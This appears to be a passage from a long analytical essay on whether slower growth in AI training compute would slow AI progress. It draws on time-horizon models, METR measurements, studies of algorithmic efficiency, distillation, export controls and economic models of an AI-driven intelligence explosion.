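Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differ in compute but use the same methods. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other time horizons from scores on standard tests. If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines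 should have the same slope.

With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test, a single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²) over about four orders of magnitude in compute. The gains levelled off somewhat at the top of that range.

Some of the levelling off may come from Meta's use of the same text to train every size of Llama 3.1. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had far less text per parameter than the smallest, with 8 billion. The Chinchilla experiments showed that this wastes compute, so Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. The R² rose to 0.949, but a slight curve remained.

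This is decent evidence that more training compute lengthens the time horizon when the method stays the same. But it comes from only two families of AI models, both from 2024, before most developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. It also covers only half of the model, because comparing finished AI models can't show how quickly algorithms would improve if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. The claim that growth halves exactly depends on that rate.

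One indirect check on that other half is to use the model to calculate how fast algorithms must have improved, given γ and the growth rates of time horizon and training compute. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, close to an independent estimate from 2024. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the check would have been hard to fail.

### Research labour and the split of compute

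The main version of the model leaves out researchers and treats algorithms as improving because a company runs more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by assuming that compute is the main bottleneck in research. They test the simplification in an appendix, where algorithmic progress depends on both staff and experimental compute, with about two thirds of the weight on staff. If OpenAI's workforce keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as it had been, while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

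Hiring people at any realistic rate would therefore do little to offset slower compute growth. By the same figures, if compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the research workforce would have to grow nearly 7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. No company can hire and train people that fast, but one might be able to add AI agents at that rate.

The main version of the model assumes that no amount of extra research labour, human or artificial, speeds up algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their forecast as valid only until such an explosion begins. The model therefore isn't evidence that compute limits will prevent one.

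The assumption about constant shares matters less. A company short of chips could move some from experiments to its final training run, which takes only about a tenth of R&D compute. If it raised that share from 10% to 20% while its total stayed the same, training compute would double and experimental compute would fall by 11%. With the estimates above, the time horizon would end up about 30% longer. On the seven-month trend, that is less than three months of progress, and the company couldn't repeat the move many times.

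### METR's latest results

Capability has since grown much faster than the model assumed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for models up to early 2026. The newest figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

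| Model | Date | Length of task it can complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About one working week |

The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. If it had kept doubling every seven months, going from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to a 40-hour week would have taken until late 2027, but it took at most 19 months. In the main forecast, slower compute growth delayed week-long tasks by two years, but models can already do them, before any slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth.

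Individual time-horizon estimates are uncertain. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in May 2026, and its November update adds much longer tasks.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the times people took on tasks, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are consistently too short or too long. At the present pace, an error of that size would shift the date of a milestone by little more than four months.

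The acceleration also does not come from equal increases in task length adding less difficulty further up the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the easier stretch between GPT-4 and o1, and their progress has sped up since then, on the harder stretch.

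### Whether compute explains the acceleration

Growth in the time horizon of OpenAI's models sped up to a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Time horizon and compute had previously grown at about the same rate. If they always grew in proportion, OpenAI's compute growth would also have had to speed up, to roughly tenfold a year.

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending was growing 3-fold a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, that gives nearly 4-fold annual growth in computing power, slightly above the old trend. Spending on research alone may have grown faster or slower than the total. At 4-fold growth, the model predicts a doubling about every six months, but the measured doubling time is much shorter.

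So compute has roughly followed the fast early part of the forecast, while capability has far exceeded it. Something other than the amount of compute has changed. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). AI may also be speeding up research. The same article mentions a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

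Despite the failed prediction, slower compute growth could still slow AI progress proportionally, but from a faster starting rate. That faster rate changes which milestones a slowdown can delay. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes about two doublings of task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2027, before compute growth is likely to slow. Even if compute growth had halved in November 2026, AI would reach that milestone in early 2028, still before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues expected with no slowdown.

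### Work that is harder to check

AI is much further behind on work that depends on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work because they rely on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI can complete are much shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

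In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That suggests the agents succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person just under three hours, which is less than a tenth of a working week.

The time horizon at that level of reliability has still grown fast. In March the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the time horizon had exactly doubled, the October figure would also have been about 23%, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. This assumes that researchers gave the agents similar kinds of work in both months.

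Slower compute growth could delay this kind of work considerably, because agents have further to go before they can do it. Their time horizon would have to double 5.8 times to get from three hours to a month. If each doubling takes seven months, OpenAI's agents would complete half of month-long research tasks in early 2030. If compute grows half as fast from the start of 2028, and growth in the time horizon slows in proportion, they would reach that point in spring 2032.

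## Whether better algorithms can replace missing compute

If compute grows more slowly, algorithms have to improve faster to keep AI progress at the same pace. In the earlier example, halving the growth of compute meant algorithmic efficiency had to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Whether that is plausible depends on where past improvements came from and whether they depended on ever larger training runs.

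In the best-known estimate of past improvement, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 3-fold a year. Their statistical model assumes that methods improve steadily and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that the assumption about developers is clearly false. Parker Whitfill had argued that it could make the growth rate look up to nine times too high, and Ho accepted that this objection was potentially devastating.

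Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether researchers kept finding new improvements or a few old ones produced larger gains as compute budgets grew. If most of the gain came from growing budgets, future gains will shrink when compute stops growing.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements behind the estimate by rebuilding old methods and training small models with them. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2, the gain is 5-fold.

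The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component of a model or swap it for an older version. They covered the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and several parts of the transformer. Most changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap a good deal.

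Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These estimates brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

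Most of the missing factor could come from improvements that save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. Suppose that each further step in quality takes 100 times as much compute with an old method and only 10 times as much with a new one:

| Quality | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Step 2 | 100 | 10 | 10-fold |
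| Step 3 | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Step 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000-fold |

The new method is the same in every row. A developer who moves down a row each year still sees the gain over the old method multiply by ten each time, which looks just like a run of new discoveries. If the developer's compute stops growing, the gain stops growing too.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted the loss that no model can avoid. The remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. Halving that remaining loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. The transformer's compute advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Transformers with and without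 the newer components improved at nearly the same rate, so those components give a roughly constant gain as compute grows.

The Chinchilla correction also matters more in larger runs. It replaced Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the gain at only 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold for 1.3 × 10²² and more than 40-fold for 10²⁵.

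They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Ho's estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small improvements may explain the difference.

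The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest Llama 3.1 has about 14,000 times as many. Even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also had little practice scaling up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments support the claim that the transformer's lead grows with compute, but they are much weaker evidence of how large that lead is at the frontier.

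The share of scale-dependent gains may be higher than 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites research in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold advantage, but one estimate is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another is 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Slower compute growth immediately reduces the gains a developer gets from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers relative to LSTMs appears to grow 63% a year. That rate would fall to about 27% if compute only doubled each year, and to zero if compute stayed constant. This happens even if researchers are as productive as before, because the training runs are too small to get the full benefit of methods they already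 have. In the time-horizon model, by contrast, slower compute growth holds back algorithms because researchers can run fewer experiments.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Faster matrix multiplication is an extreme case of a gain that depends on size. Most of the computing in AI models is matrix multiplication. The textbook method needs about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and mathematicians look for methods with a lower exponent, such as one that would need about n^2.25.

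The exponent describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it leaves out any constant overhead. If the faster method has K times the overhead of the textbook one, it saves operations only when

n^0.75 > K.

The matrices in large language models have roughly 10,000 rows and columns. At that size, the faster method helps only if its overhead is less than 10,000^0.75, or 1,000, times that of the textbook method. Methods with exponents near 2.37 have so much overhead that nobody uses them. AI chips also have circuits designed for ordinary matrix multiplication, and their speed is often limited by data transfer rather than arithmetic. A lower exponent alone is therefore unlikely to relieve a shortage of compute.

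### Progress on a fixed budget

Some improvements help without extra compute, and several attempts to measure them have given similar results. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and both together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

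Patel and Han doubt that better data helps frontier models as much as it helps small ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text, while a big model has room for almost anything. Most of the collections were also selected from the same scrape of the internet, which limits how much better they can get. Patel and Han think newer model recipes were valuable mainly because they kept larger training runs from breaking down. If so, the recipes' value to a developer also depends on having more compute.

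A sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), puts the improvement in core learning methods since 2018 at less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year, leaving aside the transformer and Chinchilla. Its best example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, down from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this. The remaining 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, came from better data, better algorithms and more efficient use of the chips. Gains from using chips more efficiently can't continue for long, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

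Forethought gets a similar rate from an earlier version of the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, compared with every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the transformer.

These estimates for small models range from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year, well below the 3-fold in the earlier example. If compute doubled each year and efficiency grew 1.6-fold, effective compute would grow 3.2-fold a year. A thousandfold gain would then take 5.9 years, compared with 2.8 years at the old rates.

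Progress on larger models may be faster. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year. Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

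A single new method can also be worth more than a year of growth in compute. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the change to models that reason at length was equivalent to 10 times as much pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce. If compute grows 4-fold a year, a 10-fold increase takes about 20 months. That gain may have depended on scale as well. Reinforcement learning teaches a model little if the model almost never succeeds, and Forethought suspects that it works badly on models below a certain size. In that case, the compute that companies had already built up helped make reasoning models possible.

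### The compute needed to find an idea

Researchers have often discovered better algorithms with surprisingly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 algorithmic improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

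The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers trained each model on a machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. One H100 running at 40% of full speed could repeat all the experiments in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so a short test is enough, though some of these tests needed hardware equivalent to hundreds of H100s.

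Barnett then considered how many of the improvements researchers could have found under a compute cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Among algorithmic improvements that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used per improvement grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still small for a leading laboratory, since a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses as much compute as a thousand such projects.

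Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirms an idea in larger models. They also leave out the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. A slowdown in compute growth would stop leading companies from testing ideas only if the estimates were wrong by a very large factor, because the companies would keep all the chips they already have.

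This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an idea, while they measured how much the idea helps at different scales. The transformer took little compute to find and became very valuable in training runs hundreds of times larger than the experiments behind it.

The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as the transformer's. The older advice from Kaplan and colleagues was nearly as good as Chinchilla's in small runs, so researchers needed large ones to see clearly that it was wrong. A compute cap at the level of GPT-2 would have allowed the discovery of the transformer but prevented the Chinchilla experiments.

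Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many improvements look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Compute therefore helps researchers choose among ideas that are easy to think of. If compute stalls, a laboratory can keep testing ideas at the scales it has already reached, but it can't discover which ones would work at ten or a hundred times that scale. Forethought adds that nobody knows how much there is to find at those larger scales. The next hundredfold increase might reveal more good methods than the last one did, in which case a stall would slow progress more than the past suggests.

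### Developers with fewer chips

American export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, so their results are a rough test of how far better algorithms can replace compute. The shortage is still severe. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its hardware a lot by 2030, but says the export controls restrict its most important ways of doing so.

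DeepSeek nevertheless came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. Its engineers developed many of their own methods. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek itself, although that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work more than other people's. Four of the five each took between about 9 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. These were among the more compute-intensive items in the catalogue, but each took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so a company doesn't need the world's largest data centre to do research of this kind.

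A company that is behind can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. Ho thinks rapid progress in methods makes DeepSeek's result less mysterious, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation explains only part of how Chinese models catch up.

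How far behind a developer with little compute should be depends on how quickly matching an existing model gets easier. If the compute needed for this falls r-fold a year, a developer with one k-th of the leader's compute should be behind by

lag in years = log k / log r.

A developer with 7% of the leader's compute needs algorithms about 14 times as efficient to match the leader's results. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the lag is 2.4 years. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a median improvement of 16-fold a year, which would cut the lag to about 11 months. That median is very uncertain, as the paper's average is more than three times as high. Horinger is also only one site, so the 7% doesn't measure the gap between two companies.

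A short lag between the leading AI companies and their followers means followers can catch up with little compute once someone else has built a stronger model. We can't infer from it how fast the leaders would advance if their own compute stopped growing, because they have no stronger model to learn from. A company with few chips that overtook the leaders and stayed ahead would be better evidence that algorithms can replace missing compute.

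### Falling prices and the frontier

The price of AI at a given level of performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

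This measures the cost of running a model, while the argument about buying time depends on the compute needed to train a better one. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Chips get cheaper, and companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye offer this temporary markup as one explanation for why the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A reader of their article objected that AI companies are also selling at a loss.

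*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms raise efficiency about 3-fold a year, after an attempt to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The sceptical essay on algorithmic progress accepts that figure and attributes most of it to distillation, in which small models improve by learning from the best large ones. Each new frontier model therefore leads to cheap models that can do nearly as much.

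If the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation would help a developer match it with less compute, but it wouldn't help anyone surpass it with another 10²⁵ FLOP. If companies stopped training better models, prices would keep falling for a while as small models caught up, but the best models would not improve.

Recent progress at the frontier has come partly from reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely companies can offer reasoning models.

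More efficient inference can help to train better models, because much of the compute used in reinforcement learning goes to running the model on many tasks. Companies that need fewer chips to serve their customers can also give the spare chips to researchers. But demand has been growing faster than supply, so customers may use up most of them.

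## Whether AI that does AI research removes the compute limit

Chips that customers don't need can also run AI systems that do research. A company can't hire people fast enough to make up for much slower compute growth, but it might be able to add these AI systems that fast.

### The feedback loop

When researchers make an AI's algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. These AI researchers look for the next improvement, and finding it lets the chips run even more of them. If this loop keeps speeding up without new hardware or extra people, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

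The loop may also slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and leaves the company with twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The loop speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before. In the notation of the time-horizon model, this means λ/β is above 1. The estimate used there for OpenAI is 0.95, just below that threshold.

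This calculation leaves out the experiments that research requires. Adding researchers doesn't free up any chips to run those experiments, so a company with a million AI researchers and the same chips as before might be unable to test most of their ideas.

### How far researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this objection into a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function. If K is research compute and L is research labour, human and artificial, then

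research effort = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher.

Take equal weights and one unit of each input, so that research effort is 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

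research effort = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

As the number of researchers grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to nothing and research effort rises to 1/0.5, or 2. Unlimited researchers only double it. With a higher σ they achieve much more on the same chips:

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
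| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case human researchers alone would eventually have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With σ above 1, the loop speeds up whenever λ/β is above 1. With σ at exactly 1, labour's contribution is scaled by its weight, so if labour and compute have equal weights, λ/β has to be above 2.

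### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips got much cheaper relative to staff over those years, so the companies' response should show how readily they swap one for the other. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that value, labour would replace compute easily, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

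A second version of the analysis counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Many ideas fail at larger scales, so researchers may learn little from an experiment unless it is a reasonable fraction of the size of their company's main training runs. As those runs grow, each useful experiment needs more compute. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

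An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both results. A company keeps the same number of staff while wages double and the price of computing falls tenfold. Its training runs and its research compute both grow a thousandfold. Compute is now 20 times cheaper relative to staff, and the company uses 1,000 times as much per researcher, which implies a σ of about 2.3. But a near-frontier experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, so it hasn't replaced any of them with staff, and σ comes out at zero.

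We can't tell from these data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. Using the wrong fraction does no harm if the true fraction was constant, but if it changed a lot, both estimates could be badly off. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and they had to estimate many wages from sources such as job advertisements.

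The first version uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely.

Under the second version, a company whose compute stops growing can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, provided it also stops enlarging its training runs. A shortage of chips would then cap how much AI systems doing research could speed up progress, but it would not slow the progress that people already make, except for gains that appear only at larger scales.

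### The case that compute bottlenecks are weak

Economists' models of AI-driven growth often set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital and labour replace each other across whole economies (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks values this low exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

A reader strengthened this view with an argument from the history of AI companies, which Davidson found fairly compelling. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, so if σ were far below 1, the scarcer input would by now limit progress, and companies would pay almost nothing for more of the other. But they pay very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more chips. A low σ also implies that compute's share of company budgets should shrink as compute gets cheaper, but it has grown.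 Davidson therefore thinks σ for raw compute is probably above 0.83.

This makes a great difference to the ceiling. Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent one-off jump in research effort eventually gives a one-off gain in algorithms. With equal weights and the 0.95 estimate for λ/β, the largest possible gains are:

| σ | Maximum increase in research effort | Equivalent in algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year |
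|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 7 months |
| 0.71 | 5.7-fold | 1.5 years |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 3 years |

So even if compute does cap the effect of AI researchers, they could bring forward several years of algorithmic progress.

Davidson points out, however, that counting near-frontier experiments weakens the argument from history. Companies have expanded their training runs about as fast as their research compute, so the number of such experiments has changed little. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown about 100-fold in a decade, or perhaps 10-fold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. If σ is 0.71, a 10-fold increase with constant experiments raises research effort 2.4-fold, less than half of the 5.7-fold maximum. Companies would still want both more researchers and more chips, as they do now, and would have to keep spending more on compute just to run the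 same number of experiments.

Davidson also discusses a reader's thought experiment that counts against the near-frontier version. In it, OpenAI has its present chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as its median one today. If researchers couldn't replace experiments at all, this company would have more chips than it could use. Davidson finds that hard to believe, since slow researchers could still have a program search through designs automatically, or run all their tests at full size. Evolution produced intelligence through vast trial and error with almost no thought. He calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one, because a defender of the bottleneck can still insist that the extra chips would be useless, and no one can run the experiment.

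Time may also be a bottleneck, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a training run takes weeks no matter how clever the researcher is. Davidson accepts that this matters to some extent. But he argues that if it put a hard limit on progress, other sciences should also have reached a point where more research effort stopped helping, and that none has.

The historical argument is good evidence against a very low σ at the ratios of research labour to chips that companies have already had. But AI could multiply research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips barely changes. That ratio would be far outside the historical range, and σ might be different there.

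### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, leaves out experiments and models whether AI can take over the work of human researchers fast enough to set off an explosion. The model separates improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

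An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the research still has to wait for the people who do the rest. The company can't increase its number of AI researchers without better efficiency, so if only capability improves, it spreads the same number over more tasks.

Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that has to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability ratio is 3.45 after excluding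 time-horizon growth that comes from more compute.

Both ratios pass, but efficiency only just does. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49% of them led to an explosion. That figure depends on how the ranges were chosen and on data from before AI did much research, so it isn't a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two ratios in 80% of the combinations, which is the more reliable result. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

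Efficiency is also the input that researchers know least about. Falling prices for open models imply that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. If we count only the gains that don't depend on scale, it grows about 9% a year, which gives a ratio of about 0.1. Tadepalli pools these two estimates with two others.

The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments or training, so we can't use it to determine whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. But at the central estimate, reducing the efficiency ratio by about 6% prevents an explosion. Researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, so even a mild shortage might be enough. The model also omits AI with better research judgement than any person and the complete automation of research, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

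### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's agents now do more hours of research work than its staff. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. It counts eight hours of running time as an agent workday. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a figure of 5.7 agent workdays a day for each researcher by October, up from 0.5.

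These agents use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, valued the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth in 250 working days. Use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000 a day. The chips that run these agents can't run experiments at the same time, so a company has to divide a fixed stock of chips between agents and experiments.

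The agents' success rate depends on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. The rate was 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. People still came up with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth testing.

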